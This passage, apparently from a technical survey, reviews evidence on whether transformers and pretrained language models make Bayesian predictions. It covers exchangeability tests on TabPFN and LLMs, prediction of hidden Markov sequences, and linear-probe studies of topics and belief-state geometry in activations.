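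The match was looser for Markov chains. Aswadi and colleagues suggest that this is because the transition matrix has 90 free parameters, compared with 11 for the urn, while the two transformers are about the same size, at roughly 100,000 parameters. The paper's reference posteriors also leave out the probability of the first symbol, which the training process drew from the chain's long-run distribution. For a prompt of eight symbols, this omits one of the eight factors in the likelihood.

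The length of the continuations probably also contributes. With ten states, 400 steps give about 40 moves out of each state. For a transition with a true probability of 0.5, add-one smoothing then gives an average estimate of (1 + 20)/(10 + 40) = 0.42, so even a perfect predictor's continuations would not reproduce the memorising posterior exactly.

The regression transformer trained on eight tasks failed differently. After prompts from new tasks, its continuations matched neither reference. Aswadi and colleagues give two possible explanations but could not determine which is right. The transformer may have a posterior that differs from both references, or its law may lack the properties that predictive resampling requires, in which case the computed coefficients are not draws from any posterior.

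Such prompts are far from anything in the regression training data. The responses predicted by two independently drawn sets of eight coefficients typically differ by about 4, eight times the standard deviation of the noise. Eight pairs from a new task would therefore almost never occur in training, so the loss barely constrains what the transformer predicts after them, which could lead to either kind of failure.

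### The trained law is only approximately right

The representation theorems apply to the transformer's own law, not to the law of its training data. If the two laws were identical, the transformer's would have the data's symmetry. Training only brings them close, and small prediction errors can add up over a long continuation. For example, if a transformer's loss exceeds the minimum by 0.001 nats per token, the divergence between the two laws over 400 tokens is 0.4 nats. Pinsker's inequality then guarantees only that the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most about 0.45.

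Averaging the predictions of two rules can also destroy a symmetry that both rules have. Park and colleagues reproduced their transformers' predictions almost perfectly with a weighted average of the four rules, using one set of weights for each stage of training. A simpler example is an equal average of the predictions for a known fair coin and those of the rule (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). Both laws are exchangeable, but the average gives 110 a probability of 7/64 (about 0.109) and 101 a probability of 5/48 (about 0.104). To preserve exchangeability, the weights would have to change with the evidence, as Bayes' rule requires. The predictions of a transformer halfway between memorising and generalising may therefore not match any prior exactly.

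The theorems also concern infinite sequences, whereas the urn transformers accept at most 256 tokens, including a start token. Even if the 255 draws were perfectly exchangeable, Diaconis and Freedman's bound on the distance between the distribution of the first 16 draws and a mixture would be 16 · 15/255, or about 0.94, where the maximum distance is 2. That is too weak to guarantee a good approximation.

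For exchangeable data, predictions still converge if they are almost a martingale and the deviations have a finite sum. Aswadi and colleagues know of no similarly relaxed conditions for Markov exchangeable data, so the theory requires exact Markov exchangeability and recurrence in that case.

They did not check any of these conditions on their own transformers. They argue that matching a known reference validates the recovered distribution. This is reasonable for their successful cases, but it works only where we already know what the posterior should be. For an unfamiliar predictor, we would need to check the conditions directly.

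### Checks on TabPFN

TabPFN is a good candidate for such a check because it is a Bayes-filtered transformer that people use on real data. Given a table of example rows and the inputs of a new row, it predicts the missing response. Its developers trained it on millions of synthetic tables, each with rows drawn independently from one randomly chosen process. Its predictions do not depend on the order of the example rows, so it satisfies the order condition by design. But exchangeability also requires the swap condition, which the design does not guarantee.

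Thomas Nagler and David Rügamer reported a simulation in which TabPFN's predictions were not a martingale. They therefore used TabPFN only for the first prediction and continued with a different rule whose predictions are a martingale. Two later groups tested whether TabPFN meets one of the weaker conditions.

Fortini, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Framework for Uncertainty Decomposition in TabPFN*, examined the drift, which is the average change in the prediction for a fixed input when one more row is added. A martingale has zero drift. Their condition allows some drift if its expected size, summed over all future rows, is finite. If the expected size falls like n^(−β), β must be greater than 1. Their formula for TabPFN's uncertainty uses a stronger condition, which requires β to be greater than 1.5.

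They kept the test simple so that they could calculate the drift exactly for any table. The input had four possible values and the response had two, so there were eight possible next rows. Each of 100 runs started with 25 rows from a known process and added 1,000 rows sampled from TabPFN's own predictions. TabPFN averages its predictions over several shufflings of the columns. The estimate of β was 0.87 with 8 shufflings (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.98) and 0.73 with 16 (0.67 to 0.80).

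Taken at face value, both estimates violate even the weaker condition. But late in the runs, the drift approached the limits of numerical precision. The test averages the drift's absolute size, so numerical errors don't cancel and make the drift seem to shrink more slowly than it does. Fortini and colleagues therefore found it hard to tell whether the sum was finite, though they saw no sign of the faster decline that the stronger condition requires. Aswadi and colleagues report that a later version of the work introduced a new, weaker condition, which lets positive and negative drift cancel. The results were favourable for a small transformer trained on coin tosses but still inconclusive for TabPFN.

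Ng and colleagues tested Battiston and Cappello's condition on a yes-or-no response with two input variables. They started from 100 rows, extended the table to about 1,100, and added up the gaps between the current prediction and the average prediction after one more row. For the condition to hold, this running total must level off, but it kept growing at the ten input points they tried. They could not tell whether this was a real violation, because at these table sizes the gaps were smaller than TabPFN's numerical resolution.

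Ng and colleagues then looked directly at the results of predictive resampling. In most of their experiments, the regression coefficients computed from the growing table settled, usually within 500 simulated rows. The resulting 95% credible sets contained the true coefficients about as often as they should. They conclude that the formal conditions are stricter than necessary.

That is good evidence that the method is useful for estimating coefficients, but weaker evidence about TabPFN's latent. Estimates based on a whole table tend to settle as the table grows, because each new row has less influence. In a table of 1,000 rows, one more row changes the share of positive responses by less than 0.001, so a slow drift could easily look like convergence. Good coverage shows that the sets are wide enough and in the right place, but methods without a prior can achieve that too.

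## Do pretrained language models meet the conditions?

A language model trained on text from the internet has no known prior, so we cannot compare its posterior with a correct one, as Aswadi and colleagues did with their small transformers. We can still test whether its predictions have the properties the theorems require. When the order of the data does not matter, the easiest property to test is whether the predictions are conditionally identically distributed (c.i.d.), meaning that all future observations have the same predictive distribution given the past. Researchers have tested this with simple random data and with quiz questions. Others have given models sequences from hidden Markov models, where order matters.

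### Random data in a prompt

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran what seems to be the first direct test. They used Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each prompt described how the data arose and listed some observations, and the model continued the list. There were three kinds of data:

- tosses of a coin that gives a 1 with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7;
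- numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1;
- records of patients, half of them with a fever, in which 70% of those with a fever and 30% of the others have a fictional disease.

In the main coin experiment, the prompt listed 50 tosses, and each model generated 200 continuations of either 25 or 100 tosses. Falck and colleagues calculated three statistics from the continuations. The first is the average of a continuation's first half minus the average of its second half. Its expected value is zero for a c.i.d. sequence, so a consistent difference means the predictions drift.

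The second statistic compares how often two ones are next to each other with how often they are k places apart. These frequencies should also be equal on average. A model that alternates too regularly between 0 and 1 fails this check even if its overall share of ones stays constant.

The third statistic measures uncertainty. Each continuation gives an estimate of the coin's bias, and the statistic is the width of the interval that contains the middle half of these estimates.

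To allow for chance, Falck and colleagues repeated the procedure 300 times with an exact Bayesian predictor that had a uniform prior. A language model passed a check if its statistic fell within the range that contained 95% of the exact predictor's results. The first two statistics have an expected value of zero under every prior, so a model cannot fail these checks just because its prior is not uniform.

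### Short and long continuations

With 25 generated tosses, most models passed. GPT-4 failed for the coins with probabilities 0.3 and 0.5, and the smaller GPT-3 model also did badly. With 100 generated tosses, failures were more common. Falck and colleagues also had Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B continue 100 tosses with 1,000 more, and the share of ones kept rising.

The results for 25 and 100 tosses differ partly because of the test itself. With 200 continuations from a fair coin, chance alone can make the averages of the two halves differ by about 0.03 if each continuation has 25 tosses, but only by about 0.014 if each has 100. A model could therefore pass the 25-toss test with a drift that the 100-toss test would detect. The steady rise over 1,000 tosses is better evidence that predictions drift.

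Falck and colleagues expected a model to be more likely to depart from the correct predictions at some point in a long continuation. If the chance of departing is 1% at each step, the chance of doing so at least once is 22% in 25 steps and 63% in 100. They therefore concentrated on short continuations and removed outliers before calculating the first two statistics.

The normal data were harder, probably because each number takes several tokens. With a mean of −1, 100 observations and 50 generated numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5's numbers had a variance of only 0.71, but a Bayesian predictor that knows the variance is 1 must predict a variance of at least 1, because uncertainty about the mean can only add to it. With a mean of 0, the models often passed when the continuations were short. Falck and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the patient records, and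 both deviated from the exact predictor.

The uncertainty experiments used a fair coin and continuations half as long as the prompt. For an exact predictor, four times as many observations roughly halve the width of the interval. The interval shrank more slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's interval was also too narrow when there were few observations. A prior concentrated near one half could explain this, but the interval would then have stayed narrow as the data grew, and it became too wide. Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3 model came closer to the exact predictor.

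GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally had the worst results, and they were the only models tested that had instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Falck and colleagues suggest that this tuning may make the predictions less Bayesian. This is plausible because the argument that training leads to posterior predictive probabilities applies to next-token prediction on a fixed distribution of data, not to later training with other goals. But two models are too few to separate the effect of tuning from other differences. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

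Falck and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 model on 10,000 sequences of coin tosses, each with its own randomly chosen bias. This brought the model closer to satisfying the c.i.d. property, though it still failed some checks.

### Does failure mean "not Bayesian"?

Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They argue that a correctly specified Bayesian model of independent draws from an unknown distribution is exchangeable and therefore c.i.d., so a predictor that is not c.i.d. cannot be using such a model.

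They also argue that exchangeability is the right requirement here because we know how the data arose. They give the model this information too, by describing the tosses in the prompt as "independent, identically distributed". Their main example is a drug trial with 100 patients. After 50 results, the company uses a language model to simulate the other 50 patients and decide whether to continue. The design of the trial guarantees that the order of the patients is irrelevant. If the predictions drift, the forecast for a patient depends on how many other patients the model has simulated first, even though simulating them adds no information.

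This shows that the models' laws after these prompts are not exchangeable, and that we cannot treat their continuations as samples from a posterior for the coin or the drug. The models could still be Bayesian predictors with a different model of the data. For example, suppose a Bayesian predictor models the data as coming from our low or high state, which switches with probability 0.1 at each step and emits a 1 with probability 0.2 when low and 0.8 when high. After 000, it assigns probability 0.28 to a 1 at the next position but 0.47 to a 1 ten positions ahead, because the state may have switched by then. Its continuations drift and would fail the first check, even though every prediction follows exactly from Bayes' rule.

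A language model's predictions should allow for change even when the prompt says that the tosses are independent, because a document with that opening might continue with real tosses, made-up tosses, or a new topic. Falck and colleagues themselves suggest that a language model may have a hierarchy of states for different tasks and may update its belief about them at every step. Such a predictor could be Bayesian about the whole document without treating the tosses as exchangeable.

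However, this defence can explain away any result, because every law can be written as a mixture in some way, and under every law the probability of a fixed future event is a martingale. To test whether a predictor is Bayesian, we must therefore specify which model of the data it is supposed to use. Falck and colleagues specified one, and the language models they tested did not reliably fit it. Anyone who proposes a model with changing states should likewise derive predictions from it, such as how much more the latest tosses should count than earlier ones.

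A model can pass the checks without being exchangeable, because the c.i.d. property and the conditions the statistics test are both weaker than exchangeability. In the first two checks, Falck and colleagues also shuffled the observed tosses before generating each continuation, so a model whose predictions depended on the order of the prompt could still pass on average. They cite earlier work in which reordering the examples in a prompt reduced a model's accuracy at classifying texts from near the best available to chance.

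### Answering the same question a hundred times

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the c.i.d. property on multiple-choice questions, which are closer to ordinary use. Their main models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They prompted the model to list 100 answers to one question, one letter per line, by assigning each option a probability and sampling every line independently from these probabilities. Because there were only four or five options, they could read the model's exact probability for each one instead of estimating it from samples.

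When Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly answered a question from CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, its average probabilities shifted markedly over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. The early shift violates the c.i.d. property. Kim and colleagues compare this period to the burn-in of a simulation, whose early output statisticians discard. They suggest that the first few answers give the model information about its own uncertainty and that later answers add little.

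A sequence can have constant averages without being c.i.d., as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the known chain that switches with probability 0.9 has an average of one half at every position if it starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability, but it is not c.i.d. Kim and colleagues therefore also took specific short histories and compared the prediction for the next answer with the predictions for later answers. The difference shrank as the list grew, which is better evidence of approximate stability than constant averages are.

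Adding "seed" answers to the prompt shortened the early drift. These were the letters the model gave when asked the question in the usual way, either once or five times independently, and they were placed at the start of the list. Fine-tuning the models so that their early predictions matched their own later ones reduced the drift further. This shows that training can produce the property, but not that the original models had it. A larger model, OLMo-3.1-32B, showed the same early drift and the same benefit from seeds.

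The distribution on which the answers settle is not simply the one that the model uses when asked directly. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, as a percentage, when Kim and colleagues took the most probable option as its answer:

| | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long list, no seeds | 46.0 | 62.6 | 50.0 |
| Long list, one seed | 59.2 | 77.8 | 74.0 |
| Long list, five seeds | 61.2 | 80.7 | 78.0 |
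| Direct question | 61.2 | 80.5 | 78.0 |

Without seeds, the list settled on much worse answers. Kim and colleagues argue that seeding leaves the final distribution unchanged if one averages over the possible seeds. This would follow from the law of total probability if the seeds had the same distribution as the first answers in an unseeded list. But the seeds come from a different prompt and, judging by the accuracies, they lead to a different final distribution.

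The instruction to sample independently also limits what the test can show about a latent variable. If a model followed it perfectly, its probabilities would never change, so it would pass the test without inferring anything from the earlier answers, and its martingale posterior would be a single point.

### Sequences with a hidden state

A good predictor of data from a hidden Markov model should fail tests of exchangeability, because the hidden state changes. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave such sequences to open Qwen and Llama models without further training, with only the visible symbols in the prompt. A Bayesian predictor for this task would have to infer the transition and emission probabilities, which are a static latent, as well as the current hidden state.

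They tried 234 settings with between 2 and 64 hidden states and as many as 64 symbols, and generated 4,096 sequences of 2,048 symbols for each setting. They varied the randomness of the transitions and emissions, as well as the second-largest eigenvalue of the hidden chain's transition matrix, which is the factor by which the influence of an earlier state shrinks at each step. The influence halves at every step when this eigenvalue is 0.5, and about every 69 steps when it is 0.99.

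Dai and colleagues compared language models with the Viterbi algorithm, which was given the true parameters. They counted a model as having converged when its accuracy was within 0.025 of the algorithm's and at least 95% as high. The models converged reliably when the data had little randomness and the influence of the chain's past states faded quickly. More randomness or slower fading delayed convergence or prevented it within 2,048 symbols. Some of these cases were hard for the Viterbi algorithm too, so low accuracy alone does not show that a model has failed. With the amount of randomness held constant, the number of hidden states did not affect the speed of convergence.

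The same pattern appeared in animal data. Given more than 1,000 earlier trials, the language model predicted the left-or-right choices of seven mice with an average accuracy of 86.2%, compared with 82.2% for an HMM-based model built by neuroscientists. On a task where rats had to keep adapting to changing rewards, longer contexts hardly helped the language model, and a specialised model did much better.

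The optimal predictor of the next symbol averages over all possible hidden states. Dai and colleagues used the Viterbi algorithm to find the most probable path of hidden states, then predicted the next symbol from the last state on that path. They call the resulting accuracy the theoretical optimum, which is not quite right. If the next state is low with probability 0.6 and high with probability 0.4, the optimal probability of a 1 is 0.6 · 0.2 + 0.4 · 0.8 = 0.44, whereas a predictor that considers only the low state gives 0.2.

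In the follow-up, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) replaced this standard with the exact optimal predictor. They tested 12 open models with up to 8 billion parameters in 75 settings, each with four hidden states. With some exceptions, the models' predictions approached the optimal ones as the context grew to 4,096 symbols. No simpler method they tried matched the models in every setting.

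They nevertheless conclude that the models do not carry out optimal inference. Instead, the models seem to learn from the context how the last few symbols predict the next one. In one setting with noisy symbols and a slowly changing hidden state, Qwen-3-1.7B's performance matched that of such a short-window rule from about the 64th symbol onward.

Near-optimal accuracy is weak evidence that a model tracks a hidden state. The 2025 study found that when the influence of the chain's past fades quickly, a predictor with the true parameters does almost as well using only the latest symbols. A mixture of low-order Markov chains, whose only latent is static, could then predict almost as well as a mixture of HMMs. To distinguish them, we need slowly changing states or a direct test of the symmetry.

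### Swapping blocks

No published work seems to test directly whether pretrained language models are Markov exchangeable. The closest work trains transformers on suitable data. For example, *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) uses transformers trained on mixtures of Markov chains, for which the ideal predictions are Markov exchangeable by construction. Testing an existing model directly would be fairly simple if we can read its next-token probabilities.

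Take a sequence that contains two separate stretches with the same first symbol and the same last symbol, and swap them. This leaves the first symbol of the sequence and all its transition counts unchanged. Fortini and Petrone note that a law is Markov exchangeable if and only if no such swap changes the probability of a sequence. The test therefore consists of the following steps:

1. Write a prompt which says that a sequence comes from a Markov chain with unknown transition probabilities.
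2. Generate many sequences from such chains and make a swapped copy of each.
3. Multiply the model's next-token probabilities to find the probability of each sequence after the prompt.
4. Compare the logarithms of the probabilities within each pair.

Swaps that separate or bring together runs of similar symbols can be much better than others at revealing a changing state. For example, the strings 00010111 and 01000111 have the same first symbol and transition counts, but their probabilities under the HMM that switches between low and high with probability 0.1 are about 0.0039 and 0.0028, a difference of about 40%. The probabilities of 001010 and 010010 under the same HMM differ by only 2%.

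Comparing complete sequences before and after a swap includes every prediction along the way. Checking only that the next prediction stays the same is not enough, as Fortini and Petrone's example with whole numbers shows. If the comparison fails, the individual predictions would help explain why, for instance by showing that recent transitions affect them more than older ones.

Reorderings that change the transition counts, such as 011000 for 001010, are a useful comparison for block swaps. If a model's probabilities change under these reorderings but hardly change under block swaps, its law is close to Markov exchangeable without being exchangeable. If neither kind of reordering changes the probabilities, the model may be ignoring the order of the symbols.

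A test should use the model's original probabilities, because lowering the sampling temperature can break the symmetry. Dai and colleagues considered only the tokens that stood for symbols and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one at each step. This creates a new distribution, which may have a symmetry that the original lacks or lack one that the original has. A careful test would report results for both the original and the rescaled probabilities. It would also keep every symbol to a single token and include any separator that follows it, so that a swap does not change how the text divides into tokens.

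In ordinary prose, the test with single words would certainly fail, because swaps can change who did what to whom. For order k, the two swapped stretches must share their first k and last k tokens. Long runs of tokens rarely repeat, so a text offers few swaps to test as k grows. Lists of separate records are more promising, because we can treat each record as a symbol and test whether the model uses anything about their order beyond which kind of record follows which.

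## What activations show about topics, counts and belief states

Block swaps and other tests based on probabilities measure what probabilities a predictor assigns to sequences, but not how it computes them. To study how a transformer does this, researchers look at its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each prediction. At every token, a transformer has a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to this list. Several groups have searched these lists for topics, running counts and beliefs about a hidden state.

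### What a predictor has to keep

Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, start from the idea of a predictive sufficient statistic. This is a summary s of the past that satisfies

P(next symbol | past) = P(next symbol | s(past))

so a predictor could discard everything else. For exchangeable data, the symbol counts are such a summary. After 5 ones and 27 zeros, the rule (r + 1)/(r + s + 2) needs only the numbers 5 and 27. The posterior, Beta(6, 28), would do equally well, and the counts determine it. For an HMM whose parameters the predictor has learned in training, the belief state is sufficient.

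For a mixture of HMMs, such as our slow and fast chains, the predictor needs a joint belief, with a probability for every combination of component and hidden state. Each joint probability is the component's probability times the state's probability given that component.

A summary can easily satisfy the equation above, since the next-token distribution itself does. But two histories can give the same distribution for the next token and different distributions for later ones. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that a predictor with a running memory will therefore do worse later if it merges such histories.

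A transformer, by contrast, can access all the earlier tokens at every step, so it doesn't strictly need to carry a summary forward. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is much less direct for transformers. They hypothesize that the layers at each token together contain everything in the past that matters for the future.

### Linear probes

A linear probe estimates a quantity from a network's activations by multiplying each activation by a fixed weight and adding up the results. Researchers calculate the true quantity for many sequences, choose the weights that fit best on some of them, and test the probe on others.

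If the probe works, the activations contain the information in a form that later layers could easily use. This does not show that later layers do use it, or that the network computed the quantity. Activations also carry a lot of information about the tokens themselves, and the probe may be computing the quantity from that. A common control is to fit the same probe to the activations of an untrained network.

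The form of the probe also matters. Many probes end with a softmax, which exponentiates the probe's weighted sums and rescales the results to add up to one. For Shalizi's two coins, the log odds are the number of heads minus the number of tails, times log 3, so a softmax probe could compute the exact posterior from a network that stored only the two counts. The same holds for any finite list of components with independent draws, if every component gives every symbol a positive probability. The log posterior is then a weighted sum of the counts, up to a constant that the softmax removes. We therefore can't tell from such a probe's success whether the network stores a posterior or only the counts.

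### Topics in documents

Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, looked for topics as defined by latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a topic model in which each topic is a distribution over the vocabulary. A geology topic, for example, gives high probability to "mineral" and "sedimentary". To generate a document, LDA draws topic proportions from a Dirichlet distribution. For each word, it then draws a topic according to these proportions and a word from that topic. The proportions are a static latent, and the words are exchangeable.

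Real text is not exchangeable, but Zhang and colleagues argue that its topic depends little on word order. Shuffling the words of an article on geology destroys the syntax, but the article is still recognisably about geology. They therefore expected a network trained on next-word prediction to encode topic proportions even for ordinary text, where de Finetti's theorem does not strictly apply.

They began with artificial documents that do meet the theorem's conditions. Each had 100 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words and five topics. They trained a small transformer to predict the next word, then fitted a probe to recover the true topic proportions from its activations. When most documents had one or two dominant topics, the probe identified the largest topic 82.8% of the time, compared with 87% for LDA. When the proportions were more even, the probe was right 70.5% of the time and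 LDA 79.6%.

A much simpler method was more accurate than the transformer in both settings, at 85.8% and 79.4%. It gave each word a single vector, regardless of context, and learned these vectors together with the probe. Individual words therefore contain most of the information about the topic, so we can't infer much about what the transformer computed from high accuracy alone.

Zhang and colleagues therefore added a control. They built five sets of documents from five different topic models, trained one transformer on each, and fitted probes for every combination of transformer and documents. The probes worked well only for the topic model that had generated the transformer's training data. If a transformer only gave each word its own recognisable code, a probe could learn any of the topic models from it, so this result is good evidence that training shaped the activations around those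 topics. The contrast was weaker for a small version of BERT, a network that fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one.

For natural text, they used about 18,000 posts from internet newsgroups, and WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million tokens. No true topic proportions exist here, so the probes had to match the proportions that LDA inferred. The table shows how often they identified LDA's largest topic, as a percentage:

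| | Newsgroups, 20 topics | Newsgroups, 100 topics | Wikipedia, 20 topics | Wikipedia, 100 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 61.4 | 42.3 | 86.7 | 73.9 |
| GPT-2 Large | 62.4 | 43.1 | 88.5 | 74.2 |
| Llama 2 | 62.6 | 43.3 | 87.3 | 70.4 |
| BERT | 56.3 | 38.6 | 84.9 | 72.4 |
| Untrained GPT-2 | 27.3 | 13.8 | 58.1 | 32.9 |

Training clearly made topics easier to read from the activations. But an untrained network reached 58.1% on Wikipedia with 20 topics, where random guessing would give 5%. Much of that accuracy therefore comes from the words and the probe. Model size made little difference, although Llama 2 has more than 50 times as many parameters as GPT-2.

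The choice of target also limits what we can conclude from the probe. LDA computes its topic proportions from word counts alone, so the probe would succeed on any activations that preserved enough of the word counts. Zhang and colleagues themselves think it unlikely that a language model divides text into exactly LDA's topics.

Across about 700,000 tokens, GPT-2 predicted slightly better where the probe had identified the topic correctly, even after adjusting for the document and the token's position in it. This is a correlation, and the probe and GPT-2 could both simply do better on clearer passages.

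### Counts, hidden states and rectangles

Topics are hard to study in real documents because nobody knows what information an ideal predictor would keep. Zhang, Li and Griffiths therefore trained three-layer transformers from scratch on data for which they could calculate this.

For exchangeable data, they used normal, yes-or-no and exponential observations with unknown parameters. Linear probes recovered the sufficient statistics, such as the mean and precision of a normal sample, even when the parameters came from a different prior than in training. In the yes-or-no case, the probability of a one averaged 0.2 in training and 0.8 under the new prior.

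A transformer could also have passed the test by storing the whole sample. To check this, the researchers used a probe to try to recover the first ten observations from the activations at the tenth. It recovered the tenth perfectly but the other nine only roughly, so the network had discarded much of the detail about individual observations, as expected if it keeps a summary.

Another test used points sampled from one of 784 possible rectangles. The probe, which ended in a softmax, identified the correct rectangle 87.3% of the time after 20 points and 99.5% after 50. With rectangles of more uneven sizes, its accuracy was 66% and 88.5%. The posterior depends only on the number of points and their smallest and largest coordinates in each direction, so a network that stored these values would have enough information to compute it without storing 784 probabilities.

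The HMM data had four hidden states and 64 symbols. The probe identified the most probable next hidden state 90.8% of the time from the activations at the latest symbol. Its accuracy dropped to 59.8% when the target was instead the state on the most likely path through the whole sequence, as found by the Viterbi algorithm. This comparison is not quite fair, because the most likely path also depends on symbols that the network has not yet seen. Accuracy on the Viterbi path rose to 80.8% when the probe could use the activations at the following symbol.

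More tellingly, the probe's output from the activations at the next symbol matched the updated belief about the same hidden state 86.5% of the time, but the belief from before that symbol only 66.6% of the time. We would expect this from a network that replaces its belief about the state as each symbol arrives.

### The shape of a belief

Shai and colleagues tested a stricter prediction, about the geometry of the beliefs. If an HMM has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. They used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. Each symbol moves the current belief to a new point, mapping the whole triangle into a smaller region inside it. Repeating these maps produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller distorted copies of itself.

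They trained a transformer on sequences from Mess3 and used linear regression to find the two-dimensional projection of its 64 final-layer activations that best matched the beliefs. The fractal appeared and became sharper as training went on. It also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the sequences and applied it to the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences before fitting, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone did not produce the fractal.

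But experiments on Mess3 cannot distinguish a representation of beliefs from one of next-token predictions. The final layer has to produce next-token distributions anyway, and in Mess3 the distances between them closely follow the distances between beliefs. Shai and colleagues therefore turned to a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token distribution.

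In this case the beliefs could be read from all the layers together, but not from the final layer or any other single layer. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched distances between next-token distributions with an R² of only 0.31. The transformer thus preserved distinctions that did not matter for the next token but would matter for later ones.

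A transformer does not have to encode beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite one that Rick Goldstein built by hand. It predicts the same process perfectly, but a linear probe cannot find the beliefs in it. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks beliefs. Shai and colleagues also stress that they did not test whether their network updates its beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule.

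Later work suggests that the encoding is approximate. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 small transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long. The probe's error kept falling, roughly in step with the prediction loss. In a single run that was another ten times longer, the error eventually rose, then began to level off. The network may have been converging to another representation close to the exact beliefs.

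According to *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures* (2025), attention cannot apply Bayes' rule one token at a time, so transformers compromise between optimal updating and what attention can compute in parallel.

### Two sources at once

These experiments used a single HMM, so the network had no static latent to infer. Ray and colleagues instead combined two versions of Mess3 with different parameters. Each sequence of 127 symbols came entirely from one version, chosen by a fair coin flip. Both versions use the same three symbols, so no single symbol reveals which version produced it.

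The joint belief covers six hidden states, three in each version. The three probabilities for one version trace out its fractal triangle, scaled by the probability that this version is the source. The triangle is large when the evidence favours that version and shrinks to a point when the evidence rules it out. Over many contexts, these triangles form a cone. Ray and colleagues therefore predicted two cones, one for each version, with one triangle growing as the other shrinks.

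They found both cones in the activations of a four-layer transformer. A linear map from the activations after the third layer recovered the joint beliefs on new sequences with an R² of about 0.985, compared with about 0.45 for an untrained network. The next-token distribution cannot account for this accuracy, because it has only two free dimensions and the joint belief has five. When the source was nearly certain, the activations varied along fewer dimensions.

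The network acquired this geometry gradually. While the prediction loss was falling, the error of the linear map also fell in every layer after the first. After the loss had nearly levelled off, the error kept falling until each layer reached its own minimum, which took longer in deeper layers. Ray and colleagues add that the geometry emerges most cleanly when the network starts training with small weights.

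The cones also suggest that the network encodes the two kinds of latent jointly. It could have encoded the probability of each version separately from the belief about the state within that version, which would carry the same information. But the joint belief is the product of those two quantities, and a linear map cannot multiply them, so a separate encoding would not explain the close fit as well. A direct comparison would fit one linear map to the joint beliefs and another to the separate quantities, and see which fits better.

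### Planting a hidden state in ordinary text

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) brought this kind of test closer to real language. Jerpelea had the language model Gemma-2-2B write ordinary-looking documents while pushing its activations in one of eight fixed directions at each token. The eight directions formed a ring, and the current direction was the hidden state. At each token it stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea could calculate the exact belief about this state at every token, and trained a new transformer on the documents alone.

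A linear probe recovered the beliefs from this transformer with an R² of 0.49. A probe of a second transformer, trained on text in which the hidden state could jump to any of the other seven states, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore comes from recognising the direction in the recent text, and only the difference of 0.08 is evidence that the first transformer learned how the state moves around the ring. The two transformers did equally well on the part of each document before the first move, where knowing the ring helps little.

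### Telling a posterior, a state and a tally apart

A network that predicts well might store a posterior over a static latent, a belief about an evolving state, or a statistic from which it can compute either when needed. The studies so far show most clearly that the relevant information is present in the activations. To tell whether the information takes one of these forms, researchers need to test the network on sequences on which the forms would differ.

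The easiest comparison uses sequences with the same counts in different orders. If the low or high state from our earlier example never switches, 000111 and 111000 both leave the probability of low at 0.5. If it switches with probability 0.1 at each step, the probability of low is 0.10 after the first string and 0.90 after the second. Activations that encode only counts, or a posterior computed from them, should be nearly the same for both strings, apart from traces of the latest tokens.

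We can use very one-sided evidence to separate counts from a posterior. With Shalizi's coins, the posterior probability of the head-biased coin is above 0.9999 when heads lead by 10, and it barely changes when they lead by 20, while the tally doubles. If the activations keep moving steadily in one direction as the lead grows, the network is storing something like a tally or the logarithm of the odds. If they level off, it is storing something closer to a probability.

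An apparent belief state may also be a summary of the last few tokens. Dai and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on an HMM with three states and three symbols, the same size as Mess3. Its attention fell mostly on a few recent tokens, and its output weights almost exactly matched the best linear rule based on the last eight tokens. Such a network can appear to track a hidden state when older symbols quickly stop helping to predict the next one.

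The Even process, which Riechers and colleagues used in their experiments, would expose a rule that uses only the last ten symbols. In this process, every run of ones between two zeros has even length. After a 0 and ten ones, the next symbol can be 0 or 1, but after a 0 and eleven ones it must be 1. The last ten symbols are all ones in both cases, so the rule would make the same prediction for both.

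None of these comparisons shows that the network uses what the probe finds. Testing that requires changing the activations and checking whether the predictions change. Dai and colleagues did this in pretrained language models and found that early layers can contain information that later computation does not use.

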